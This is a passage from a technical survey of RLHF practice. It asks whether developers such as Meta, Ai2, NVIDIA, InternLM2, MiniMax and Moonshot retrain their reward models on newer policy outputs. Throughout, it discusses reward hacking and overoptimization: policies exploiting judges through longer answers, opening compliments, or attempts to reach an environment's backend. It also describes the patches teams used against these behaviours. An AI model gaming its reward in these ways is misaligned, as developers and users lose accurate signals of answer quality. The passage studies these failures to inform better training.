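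Meta reported each version's win rate against ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts, as judged by its own reward models and by GPT-4. With Meta's reward models as judges, Llama 2-Chat passed 50% on both sets after V3. Its advantage was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, though the latest version still won more than 60%. Touvron and colleagues expected this difference because their reward models might favor their own chat model. GPT-4 is more independent but noisy, since it often disagreed with Meta's annotators on the test comparisons.

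Human raters favored the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model less than either automated judge did. On about 4,000 prompts, with three raters each, it won 36% of comparisons against ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Excluding ties, its win rate was 53%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, and raters agreed less often in this comparison than in those with a clearer winner.

The result also depended on the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). Meta had given ChatGPT the same one as its own model. When the team removed ChatGPT's prompt, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%. That eight-point shift is larger than the gap between the model's wins and losses in the main test, so the human comparison supports only rough parity with ChatGPT.

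In the safety evaluation, raters judged answers to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, and Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was comparable to or lower than the other models'. Meta used its own prompts and rating standards, and the team warned that the standards were likely to favor its models.

Meta's red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, gives the only human measure of change across successive models. The team measured how many violation-triggering prompts one person could write per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several exercises. On average, each new candidate model also fixed 90% of the violations found in the previous exercise. These gains are substantial, but Meta used the failures for supervised fine-tuning as well as reward model training, and testers may find it harder to invent new attacks after several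 exercises.

### Did the updates prevent divergence?

Touvron and colleagues wrote that they had not yet seen their reward models diverge from human preferences, and hypothesized that "iterative model updates may be helping to prevent this". The hypothesis is reasonable, since a reward model trained on a policy's recent answers should be harder for that policy to exploit.

Meta trained no version without the reward model updates, so there is nothing to compare the five versions with. Meta could have tested the updates by freezing the reward model after V1, training a second series of versions against it with the same sampling and number of PPO steps, and having annotators compare the two series. If the series with the frozen reward model had ended up with rising reward scores but worse answers, the updates would deserve credit for the improvement, whereas equally good results from both would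 mean the improvement came from other parts of the recipe.

Several other parts of the recipe could have produced the same result. Rejection sampling, the only method until V4, moves a policy only a limited distance in one pass, and PPO came last and ran briefly. From V4 on, the pool of old samples also tied each version to answers that earlier policies had written. The reward models were trained on more than a million comparisons. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, more comparisons helped even when the reward model wasn't updated, so the amount of data alone might have been enough at this level of optimization.

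The open-data reward model may have been too weak to detect a divergence. Meta does not report its accuracy, but the public reward models Meta tested agreed with annotators on only 52.8% and 53.8% of its helpfulness comparisons, where chance would give 50%. A model that weak can still show a large trend when its scores are averaged over many prompts, but it could easily miss a modest one. The open-data model had also never trained on answers from the later versions of Llama 2-Chat. Meta's own reward models had trained partly on public data, so they could share the open-data model's mistakes.

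The decline in V3's rhymes is another reason for caution, because people noticed it and the reported progress continued anyway. Overoptimization may not have caused the decline, but the episode makes it harder to treat automated scores that show no problem as proof that nothing had gone wrong.

Later evidence from Meta counts against a strong version of the hypothesis. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a character chatbot that the company updated over fifteen versions, and reports that the twelfth overfitted its reward model.

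### Llama 3: a reward model that only selects

Meta kept the rounds for Llama 3 but relied on the reward model less. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training (all the training after a model has learned to predict text) on a model with 405 billion parameters. In each round, Meta collected new comparisons, retrained the reward model, and used it to choose answers for supervised fine-tuning. Meta then trained the fine-tuned model further with DPO, which does not use the reward model.

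Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. Meta says it did this because recent comparisons are closer to what the current policy writes. DPO raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, so it gains little from learning to avoid answers the policy no longer gives. A reward model has to score whatever answers the policy samples, good or bad, and older comparisons still help it score the bad ones.

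After every round, Meta deployed several models for annotation and drew the two answers for each prompt from different models. Some were specialized, such as a model trained mostly on code. Annotators could also edit the answer they chose, producing a ranking of three answers with the edited one first. For both the reward model and DPO, Meta kept only comparisons where the preferred answer was "better" or "significantly better". If near-ties became more common over the six rounds, as they had for Llama 2, this filter removed a larger share of comparisons in later rounds.

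In rejection sampling, Meta drew between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round.

Selection of this kind puts a reward model under less pressure than PPO does, because the reward model can choose only among answers that the policy already gives. Suppose the reward model gives its highest scores to answers with a flaw that appears in one answer in 10,000. About 0.3% of draws of 30 answers would include a flawed one, and the reward model would select it each time. The flaw would then be thirty times as common among the selected answers as it was before, and no error can increase by more than that factor in a single pass. By the same bound as for Anthropic's best-of-16 samples, the KL divergence from the policy's ordinary answers is at most about 3.4.

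PPO has no such limit. Each update can make a high-scoring flaw slightly more common in the next batch, and over thousands of answers the policy can end up producing it every time.

Selection is gentler, but it can still do harm because its effect compounds over the rounds. If Meta had never corrected the reward model, and each new policy had copied the selected answers exactly, the flaw in the example would appear in 0.3% of answers after one pass, 9% after two, and 93% after three. Retraining the reward model can interrupt this growth. After the first pass, about 60 of every 10,000 comparisons would include a flawed answer, and if annotators disliked the flaw, the retrained model could learn to score it lower. In practice the growth would also be slower, because the selected answers were only part of the fine-tuning data, and DPO then trained the model on people's own choices.

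Meta tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a benchmark of how well models follow precise instructions. It gives no figures for the comparison. DPO's advantage could mean that PPO was exploiting errors in the reward model, or that PPO was harder to tune at this size. Meta also avoided PPO because it considered such algorithms less stable and harder to scale.

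Meta also used the reward model to clean the fine-tuning data. It counted an example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it the highest rating. The two signals often disagreed, and using both found more of the good examples in an internal test set than either did alone, so the reward model still missed some good examples after repeated updates.

### No result for any single round

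Meta's description of the six rounds and their data includes no score for any round. It gives no reward model accuracy, no win rate of one round's model over the previous round's, and no comparison with a model that skipped a reward model update. Meta lists the shares of preference comparisons that covered general English (82%), coding (7%), multilingual tasks (5%), and reasoning and tool use (6%), but not how many comparisons there were, whereas Touvron and colleagues gave counts for every batch.

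The rounds also differed in many ways. Meta made prompts more complex as the model improved, adjusted the mix of fine-tuning data each time, and introduced system prompts in later rounds to steer the tone and format of the sampled answers. It also averaged models from different experiments at the reward modeling, fine-tuning and DPO stages. Because of these changes, even a full table of scores by round wouldn't show how much the reward model contributed.

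Meta made some corrections without the reward model. In the early rounds, it found its data full of emojis, exclamation points and apologies, and it removed or rebalanced them with hand-written rules. Meta doesn't say where these patterns came from. A reward model could learn them from annotators who like them, and new comparisons from the same annotators would then bring them back.

Meta found that training its largest model on code data the model had generated itself did not help and sometimes made it worse. Meta then had the model write programs and ran them through error checks and automatically generated tests. When a program failed, the model got the error messages and tried again, and only solutions that passed every check entered the training data. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but were corrected this way. The tests supplied information that the model's own answers lacked.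 Human comparisons serve the same purpose in a reward model refresh, but annotators can tire or come to favor certain styles.

### Llama 4: updating the prompts

Meta changed the order of training again for Llama 4. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (5 April 2025), describes post-training as light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta had found that heavy fine-tuning and DPO constrained the model too much, which limited exploration during reinforcement learning and hurt its reasoning, coding and math. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent synthesis of the public material, lists the same three stages.

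The announcement describes repeated updating. For the Maverick model, Meta alternated between training the policy and using it to filter the prompts, keeping only those of medium or high difficulty. As the policy improved, this kept training focused on tasks it had not yet mastered. Meta called the method a "continuous online RL strategy" and said it gave a good trade-off between accuracy and compute, but published no comparison.

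Such filtering changes which prompts the policy trains on but not how its answers are scored, so it is not a refresh. For Behemoth, the larger model that served as a teacher for the others, Meta chose hard prompts by how often the policy passed in several attempts. That suggests tasks such as math problems or code, where the reward can come from checking the result. But Maverick was also a general chat model, and conversations can't be graded with a test. Meta may have used a learned reward model for those prompts, and may have retrained it along the way, but the announcement never mentions a reward model.

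Meta also reports a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous models' answers, but that rating is for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. Meta used a final DPO stage to address remaining problems with answer quality. This stage needed pairs of better and worse answers, and Meta does not disclose who ranked them or which version of the model wrote them.

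## Do the open recipes Tülu 3 and Nemotron refresh their reward models?

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and NVIDIA publish much of the data and code behind their models, so it is easier than with Llama 4 to see what they repeated and who judged the answers. Ai2's Tülu 3 goes through its training stages once, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and automatic checks do most of the judging. NVIDIA pays people to rate answers, but in separate campaigns for successive generations of models.

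### Tülu 3: one pass through three stages

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how Ai2 turned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Ai2 fine-tuned each model on example answers to about 939,000 prompts, then ran DPO on synthetic comparisons. It finished with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. The team tried many mixtures of data, but each final model went through the stages once.

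For the DPO stage, Ai2 usually collected answers to each prompt from four models, picked at random from a pool of open and commercial models. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and a random answer with a lower average became the rejected one.

For some prompts, one of the two answers came from Ai2's own model after supervised fine-tuning. Lambert and colleagues call these pairs on-policy because DPO starts from that same model. They list 19,444 of them, about 7% of the pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 6% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Including these pairs gave better average benchmark scores than using only other models' answers.

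That supports the idea that a model learns more from comparisons involving its own answers, but it is not a refresh, because the on-policy pairs, like Anthropic's base data, come from a model that has had no preference training yet.

On Ai2's 12 benchmarks, DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 60.6 to 64.7, and RLVR added another 0.4. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares chat answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, DPO raised the win rate from 12.4% to 33.5%. But the safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2 with DPO and to 85.5 after RLVR, perhaps partly because GPT-4o's four criteria did not include safety. In a process with repeated rounds, the next batch of comparisons could have targeted safety.

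### What Ai2 used reward models for

Ai2 trained reward models, but none of them supplies the reward in the final recipe. To compare PPO with DPO, the team trained one reward model, once and without tuning, on the same pairs that DPO used. PPO scored slightly lower than DPO on average and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. The comparison doesn't show how PPO would do with a refreshed reward model, because nobody rated the PPO policy's own answers.

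The final recipe still uses a reward model, trained on the DPO pairs, as the starting point for PPO's value model. The value model estimates how much reward the policy can expect, which lets PPO tell whether an answer did better or worse than expected. In Ai2's tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, starting from the reward model worked better than starting from the DPO policy. The value model then learns to predict the checker's rewards, so mistakes in the original reward model do not affect its training target.

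The closest thing to a refresh was an experiment that Ai2 abandoned. In online DPO, the current policy writes two answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair. Ai2's judge was a reward model trained on about 82,000 public preference pairs, then on synthetic math pairs that included answers from Ai2's own fine-tuned model. Ai2 took a policy that had already been through DPO and trained it with this judge for 200,000 episodes on math problems. The policy's GSM8K scores improved little or not at all, and its scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell.

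This is only weak evidence against refreshing. The team updated the reward model once, using added answers from the model before DPO and ratings from GPT-4o rather than people. Learned rewards are also poorly suited to math, where a wrong solution can read well. Lambert and colleagues did not explore the method extensively and suggested that other sampling methods or reward models might do better.

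Ai2 also tried repeated rejection sampling but dropped it because the gains were minimal for the computing power required. Ai2 found that publicly available models can struggle to judge which answer is best. Results were much better when the judge could also choose the original answer from the fine-tuning data. Many of those originals came from people or from stronger models such as GPT-4o, so answers from Ai2's own model often improved little on them.

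### Replacing the reward model with a checker

In the RLVR stage, the checker's result replaces the reward model's score. An answer earns 10 if it passes and 0 if it fails, less the usual KL penalty. The final 8-billion-parameter run set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.05, so the penalty cancels the reward for a correct answer only if the policy has become $e^{200}$ times more likely to write it. Ai2 used 7,473 prompts from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH, and 14,973 with constraints that a program can verify, such as a required number of paragraphs.

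A checker of this kind doesn't become outdated as the policy changes, because it was not trained on an earlier policy's answers. It compares the final number with the known solution, whichever model wrote the answer. It can still score answers incorrectly. When Ai2's evaluation of MATH accepted answers in several formats instead of one, scores sometimes rose by up to 10 points.

Tülu 3 tested whether adding a reward model's scores to the checker's verdicts would help. On GSM8K, across six settings of β, the checker alone did better, and the combined reward gave noisier results, especially in the average over all benchmarks. This is to be expected, since the reward model is often wrong and the checker is nearly always right. The result doesn't apply to open-ended chat, where no checker exists and a learned score may be the only signal available.

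Overoptimization also occurred with verifiable rewards. As the team lowered β and the policy moved farther from its starting point, average scores usually dropped. The checker rewarded the actual goal, solving the problem, but it covered only math, and nothing in the reward protected the policy's other skills. A refreshed reward model covering many kinds of prompts might have detected the loss, whereas more training against the math checker would not have.

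Ai2 also wrote a test of instruction-following with 52 constraints absent from the standard benchmark, IFEval. The final 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on the new test. Llama 3.1's own chat model of the same size had a similar gap, so RLVR is not the obvious cause. Lambert and colleagues suspect that models in general overfit to IFEval's constraints.

### Olmo 3 moves further from human comparisons

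Ai2 then used this approach for the language models it trains from scratch. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes chat models whose training follows Tülu 3's practices and ends with RLVR. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps DPO for its reasoning models but drops the judge. For each of 200,000 prompts, Ai2 took one answer from Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, and one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. It always treated the larger model's answer as the preferred one, whether or not it was better on that prompt.

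The method, called delta learning, relies more on the difference between the two answers than on the quality of either. Further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's answers alone made Ai2's model worse, but training it to prefer those answers to much weaker ones helped. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on a 2025 math competition rose from 57.6 to 62.7, while its IFEval score fell from 77.9 to 75.9. Ai2 chose this method partly because too few models with visible reasoning were available to form the diverse pool that Tülu 3's rating system needed.

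None of these pairs contains an answer from Olmo 3 itself, so its DPO stage resembles a reward model refresh even less than Tülu 3's does. For the version without visible reasoning, Ai2 added pairs that a GPT model had judged. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter models, reports that this larger set has about 260,000 pairs.

The policy's own answers matter in the last stage, reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts in math, coding, instruction-following and general chat. Programs check the answers where they can, and a language model acts as judge where they can't. Ai2 built this stage on GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt with one another and needs no value model. That removed the last job a reward model had in Tülu 3. The stage also has no KL penalty, according to *Where does output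 diversity collapse in post-training?*

A fixed judge could cause trouble in chat training, since the policy can learn which responses the judge scores highly. Ai2 found no sign that its rewards had run out of useful signal. It trained the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for 750 steps, then extended the run to 2,300, and performance had still not fully leveled off. But most of Ai2's benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so scores on them could keep rising even if the policy was slowly learning to exploit its judge.

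### NVIDIA's new ratings for each generation

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *HelpSteer2* that older preference datasets lose their value for training reward models as language models get better, so developers need to update them. NVIDIA therefore had about 1,000 annotators in the United States rate 21,362 answers, two for each of 10,681 prompts, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

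About 86% of the answers came from versions of three generations of NVIDIA's own models, already trained with methods including RLHF and DPO. Versions of the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4, which NVIDIA then used as the base for its strongest reward model, produced 17.4% of all the answers. The content of the data meets the standard for a refresh, because people judged answers from recent policies. But those answers were part of one large campaign, and each reward model trained for two passes over the finished dataset.

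NVIDIA comes closest to a before-and-after test in its comparison with the first HelpSteer dataset, which contained answers from a single 43-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 70B base model separately on each dataset and tested both reward models on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Accuracy was 66.1% with the old ratings and 88.8% with the new ones.

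That gain cannot be attributed to the newer answers alone. At least three people rated each answer in HelpSteer2, compared with one in the original, and NVIDIA discarded about half the ratings it collected. Agreement between annotators on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement) as the team clarified its guidelines and filtered the data. The prompts also changed, from business documents to conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

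The ratings are better evidence that old data become outdated. Average coherence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4, while its correlation with overall helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Almost all the newer answers were coherent, so coherence was less useful for telling good answers from bad ones, and factual accuracy mattered more. A reward model trained on the old ratings would have learned to give coherence too much weight.

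NVIDIA also ran cycles that updated the policy without changing the ratings. Lambert and colleagues cite the company's report on Nemotron-4 340B as an example of rejection sampling. In the general form they describe, the developer can also use the unselected answers to make DPO pairs. The developer then repeats the full pipeline, with each aligned model generating training data for the next, until performance stops improving.

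NVIDIA's iterative DPO works the same way. The current policy generates new answers in each round, but the reward model that scores them was trained on HelpSteer2, which contains people's ratings of answers from earlier models.

### Nemotron 3: a larger judge and more checkers

NVIDIA uses more verifiable rewards to train its newer models, but it still uses learned reward models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model unrelated to the older Nemotron-3 models that supplied answers for HelpSteer2. After supervised fine-tuning, NVIDIA trained the new model on verifiable rewards in many environments at once, then ran RLHF to improve its chat scores.

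The RLHF stage uses a generative reward model, which reads two answers and writes out their strengths and weaknesses before scoring and ranking them. NVIDIA built it on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, more than seven times the size of the policy. In the simulations of Gao and colleagues, larger reward models led to a higher gold reward, so a large fixed reward model may delay overoptimization.

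*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists the data behind this stage as HelpSteer3 (NVIDIA's next dataset in the series), a subset of votes from a public site where people compare chatbots, and synthetic safety examples. Nemotron-Cascade 2 reuses that dataset and trains the same kind of reward model. The human comparisons therefore predate its training and cannot include answers its policy wrote during RLHF.

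The developers used rules to handle one known weakness of reward models, a tendency to favor long answers. They adjusted the reward for answer length and gave a bonus for brevity, but only to answers of sufficient quality. Their stated aim was to limit growth in the number of tokens the model uses, but the rules also make it harder for the policy to raise its reward just by writing longer answers. A refresh could use new comparisons to train the reward model not to favor length, provided the annotators didn't prefer long answers themselves.

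*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the model family, reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable than NVIDIA's earlier method of separate stages and less prone to reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A model that trains on math, tool use and conversation together is less likely to lose one skill while learning another. Unlike a reward model refresh, this remedy changes the mix of tasks and leaves the scoring unchanged.

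Hand-written rewards need updating too. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five reinforcement learning runs on a later NVIDIA model. In the tool-use run, the reward is mainly c, the share of required criteria that the policy meets. If the policy causes an unrequested side effect, the formula becomes 0.25c − 0.25, which is at most 0. Trying to reach the environment's backend lowers the reward by 0.25. In another run, the researchers penalized long failed responses, then added a small extra term for length late in training. A developer with a learned reward model might make such a mid-run change through new comparisons.

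### RLHF Workflow: repeated rounds with a fixed proxy

Researchers at Salesforce and the University of Illinois addressed the lack of annotators more directly. Their *RLHF Workflow* is a recipe for repeated DPO in which a learned model labels preferences in place of people. The team first trained this proxy on a broad collection of open preference datasets, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each round, the current policies write pairs of answers, the proxy labels them, and the policy trains on all the pairs collected so far. The developer chooses the number of rounds, and no step of the algorithm retrains the proxy.

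The policy therefore always has labels for its own recent answers, while the standard behind those labels stays the same. The proxy adds no information to the open datasets, but the researchers conjecture that it helps because a reward model generalizes better than a policy. Their reasoning is that recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one. The proxy could then apply what it learned to new answers, and the policy could learn it from examples close to what it already writes.

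*RLHF Workflow* cites several earlier studies in which repeated training with a proxy beat a single pass over the same offline data. So gains over successive rounds in the Anthropic and Meta reports need not come from refreshing the reward model, because fresh answers labeled by an unchanged judge can also produce them.

The researchers' argument against fixed datasets also exposes a weakness in their own recipe. They object to fixed datasets because training moves the policy far from its starting point. They cite Anthropic's paper, in which the trained policy was on average more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times as likely as the starting model to write the answers it gave. But the proxy also learned from a fixed dataset. If the policy moves that far, the proxy must judge answers quite unlike those it trained on, and no new human comparisons correct it.

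### Why labels cost more than retraining

Retraining a reward model takes little compute compared with the rest of the recipe. Ai2 trained its final 8-billion-parameter reward model in 9 hours on eight GPUs, and the reinforcement learning run that followed took 65 hours, also on eight. The expense comes from the new human judgments a developer must buy for every round.

HelpSteer2 gives an idea of how many human ratings an update would need. NVIDIA kept up to three people's ratings for each of 21,362 answers, about 64,000 in all, and discarded about half of what it collected. That implies it collected roughly 128,000 ratings, or 12 for each pair of answers. At the same rate, a set the size of Tülu 3's 271,409 pairs would need more than three million ratings for a single round. A developer would also have to keep annotators available between rounds and train replacements.

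A commercial model can rate the same answers in bulk. Ai2 compared five language models as judges by training a DPO policy on each one's ratings for 10,000 prompts, and the policies' average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. Ai2 chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheaper per request and fast in batches. Ai2 also gathered human comparisons for one of its benchmarks. Its automatic grading agreed with people 69.4% of the time, while people agreed with one another 67% of the time.

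These figures make a fixed judge look attractive, but they don't show its systematic errors. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o chose the better answer 70.4% of the time, and NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model did so 87.1% of the time. With a fixed judge, the errors behind those missed questions would remain in every round.

Legal terms also help explain why NVIDIA hired annotators. Wang and colleagues note that various providers forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models, which is a serious obstacle for a company that wants others to be able to use its data commercially. Verifiable rewards avoid both the expense and the legal restrictions, since a program that checks a sum costs almost nothing to run and belongs to whoever writes it. But they cover only tasks that a program can grade.

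| Recipe | Rounds | Source of labels | Was the reward model retrained on the new policy's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (Lambert and colleagues) | One pass through three stages | GPT-4o, then automatic checks | No. One update, in an abandoned experiment, used answers from the model before DPO |
| *Olmo 3*, reasoning version | One pass through three stages | Which model wrote the answer, then automatic checks and a language-model judge | No. The DPO stage uses no reward model |
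| HelpSteer2 reward models (Wang and colleagues) | One rating campaign, then repeated DPO | About 1,000 annotators | Trained once, on ratings that include answers from recent aligned models |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | One RLHF stage, after RLVR | Human preference data and synthetic safety data | One reward model serves the single RLHF stage |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | RLHF as one stage of a longer sequence | The dataset from Nemotron 3 Nano | No. It reuses data collected for an earlier model |
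| *RLHF Workflow* | T rounds of DPO | A proxy trained on open preference data | No. The proxy labels each round but does not learn from it |

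## Which other company reports describe repeated reward updates?

The InternLM2, MiniMax-M1 and Kimi K2 reports all describe correcting a learned judge while training a policy against it. Anthropic and Meta updated on a schedule, but the timing varied among these three teams. The InternLM2 team corrected its reward model after each round, MiniMax did so when its policy's answers grew too long, and Moonshot AI updated Kimi K2's judge continuously. None of the teams reports what the updates added. A 2026 study by the Indian company Gnani.AI measures what a policy gained and lost over three rounds, one of them against a learned judge, but that judge never changed.

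### InternLM2: quick patches and slow labels

InternLM2 is a family of open models from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes three rounds of online RLHF for the 7-billion and 20-billion-parameter chat models. In each round, the team trained the policy with PPO against a frozen reward model, then used what it had learned to update the reward model.

InternLM2's reward model was as large as the policy and was trained on up to 2.4 million preference pairs. Meta had built separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, but the InternLM2 team built one and used a different system prompt for each kind of task, so it could judge a poem and a math solution by different standards.

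The team updated its reward model in two ways, which it calls the fast path and the slow path. The fast path deals with reward hacking that someone has already noticed. PPO pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers, which the team found usually made hacking easy to spot. The team then built preference pairs that showed the hacking pattern by pairing answers from early in the round's PPO run with answers from late in the same run. According to the team, 20 to 100 pairs were enough to largely stop the reward model from rewarding that pattern. The team does not say who identified the patterns or who decided which answer in each pair was better.

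A hundred pairs is about one in 24,000 of the reward model's training data, so it is surprising that so few could matter. The loss function may be part of the explanation. With P as the predicted probability that the preferred answer wins, the team used

$$-\big(1 - 2\max(0,\, P - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)^{2} \log P$$

The factor in front shrinks the loss on pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly. Suppose the model puts the better answer 2 points ahead, so that P is 0.88. The ordinary loss would be 0.127, but this one is 0.007. If the model puts the better answer 2 points behind, both losses are 2.13. The loss on the misjudged pair is then nearly 300 times the loss on the easy one, compared with 17 times under the ordinary formula. The team chose this loss to avoid overfitting on easy pairs, but it would also help a few dozen corrections have more influence on training among millions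 of comparisons.

Another term in the loss keeps scores between −5 and 5. Without it, each retrained reward model could produce scores on a different scale, and the team would have to readjust its PPO settings every time.

The slow path is closer to what Anthropic did. Professional annotators compared answers from the supervised model, an early PPO snapshot and a late one, which makes this a full refresh. The aim was to make the reward model more reliable on high-scoring answers in general. Because annotation takes time, each round used whatever labels had arrived by its launch, which might not include any on the newest policy's answers. The fast path could make up for those missing labels only on flaws that someone had noticed.

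The team reports gathering "thousands of preference patches and online preference data" over the three rounds but gives no count for any round. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2.

The only measured gain is between the supervised models and the final ones, after all three rounds.

| Benchmark | Who grades | 7B before RLHF | 7B after | 20B before RLHF | 20B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
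| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate, %) | GPT-4 Turbo | 6.9 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 21.8 |
| CompassArena, in Chinese (win rate, %) | GPT-4 Turbo | 14.1 | 28.7 | 15.2 | 31.4 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | A language model | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| AlignBench, in Chinese (out of 10) | A language model | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| IFEval (accuracy, %) | Fixed rules | 48.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 | 42.2 |

Scores rose on every benchmark that a language model grades and fell on IFEval, the only one that fixed rules grade. The team's discussion of IFEval cites the pre-RLHF scores, 48.5 and 48.7. After RLHF, the 20-billion-parameter model had the lowest IFEval score of the six models in its size group. The reward model may have taught the models a style that other language models also rate highly but that made their answers less precise. The drop could also be an ordinary side effect of PPO that no reward model update would have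 changed.

The team ran an ablation (a test that removes one component to see what it contributes) on the system prompts, and found that adding them raised the reward model's accuracy on Anthropic's online comparisons from 64.5% to 67.0%. The team ran no such test for the online rounds, though it partly credits them for PPO training that stayed "remarkably stable". Training a version for three rounds against the first reward model would have shown whether the online rounds contributed to that stability.

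### MiniMax-M1: an alarm for long answers

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, decided when to update its reward model based on the policy's behavior. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Its reinforcement learning began with tasks that rules could check, then gradually mixed in general tasks. For tasks without a rule, MiniMax used a generative reward model like NVIDIA's.

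This reward model favored longer answers over better short ones. MiniMax first tried to prevent this with training data of more varied length and quality, adversarial examples and architecture changes, but these measures frequently failed once reinforcement learning began. This finding is useful because developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test set, which can miss a bias that appears only when a policy is trained against the model.

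MiniMax then monitored the policy during training. If answers grew longer and earned more reward without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning, the team recalibrated the reward model immediately.

The team does not explain what recalibration involved or how many times it recalibrated. Recalibration might have meant collecting new comparisons that included the policy's long answers, which would be a refresh, or only adjusting the scores, which would not. All of M1's reinforcement learning took three weeks, about as long as three of Anthropic's weekly rounds, so the team seems unlikely to have collected large batches of new human labels.

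It is also hard to set an alarm on answer length, because some of the growth was useful. As M1 trained, its average answers on a set of competition math problems and a coding benchmark passed 20,000 tokens, and its accuracy on the math problems rose from 68% to 80%. When a program can check the answers, longer answers with flat accuracy are a clear warning. On open-ended prompts, the most readily available measure of success may be the reward model itself, so the alarm is likely to be least reliable on the prompts that most need a learned reward.

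MiniMax also clipped and normalized its training signals to reduce the influence of extreme scores. It reports no run that used these measures without recalibration, so readers can't tell whether clipping, normalization, or recalibration controlled the length bias, or how well.

### Kimi K2: a critic that learns from checkable tasks

In 2025, Moonshot AI used its Kimi K2 model to judge its own answers to open-ended prompts. The model writes several answers, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs against written rubrics (lists of criteria). The resulting ranking serves as the reward. Moonshot initially trained the model as a critic during supervised fine-tuning, using public and in-house preference data.

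Moonshot then updated the critic continuously throughout reinforcement learning, rather than in rounds or in response to a problem. Kimi K2 trained on both open-ended prompts and prompts with verifiable rewards, such as math problems and programming tasks with tests. The critic learned from the policy's newest answers to the verifiable prompts and the results of the checks. Moonshot reasons that a critic that gets better at judging checkable work will also get better at judging work that can't be checked.

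This is only a partial refresh. The critic's training data includes recent answers from the policy, but the labels come from programs and cover only tasks that programs can grade. The critic might learn to give a low score to a fluent proof that is wrong. It gets no new information about whether people enjoy a story or find advice condescending, and those are the judgments Kimi K2 needs a critic for.

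Moonshot used rules to handle some errors of taste. One rubric forbids opening with a compliment to the user, and another forbids sentences that explain why the answer is good. Either habit can easily raise a policy's score from a judge without improving the answer. Like InternLM2's patches, such rules can stop only the exploits that someone has noticed.

The rules penalize disclaimers and hedging and reward a single clear answer, and Moonshot acknowledges that this may make the model sound more certain than it should. Updates from checkable tasks are unlikely to correct this, because a math problem usually has one right answer.

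Moonshot doesn't report results for a version of Kimi K2 trained with a fixed critic; it only compares the finished model with competitors. On the creative writing portion of Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by a language model, Kimi K2 won 85.0% of comparisons with the baseline, while DeepSeek-V3 won 59.3%. On Moonshot's own Chinese test, Kimi K2 won 65.4% of comparisons with a version of ChatGPT and lost 17.0%. These results suggest that the whole recipe produced a model that writes well, but they don't show how much the critic's updates contributed, because the competing models differ from Kimi K2 in almost every other way.

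Labels from programs avoid the problem of disagreement between human graders. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained on preference data, but no update to it, and reports that human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of that data. The disagreements usually involved subjective, difficult or obscure prompts. Many subjective prompts have no checkable answer, so a developer would need human judgments for the prompts on which people agree least.

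### Three rounds with a judge that never changed

Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, followed a 30-billion-parameter model at Gnani.AI through three rounds of training and measured skills that the rewards did not target. The model works in English and eight Indian languages. The training signal changed from round to round, but no judge was updated in any round.

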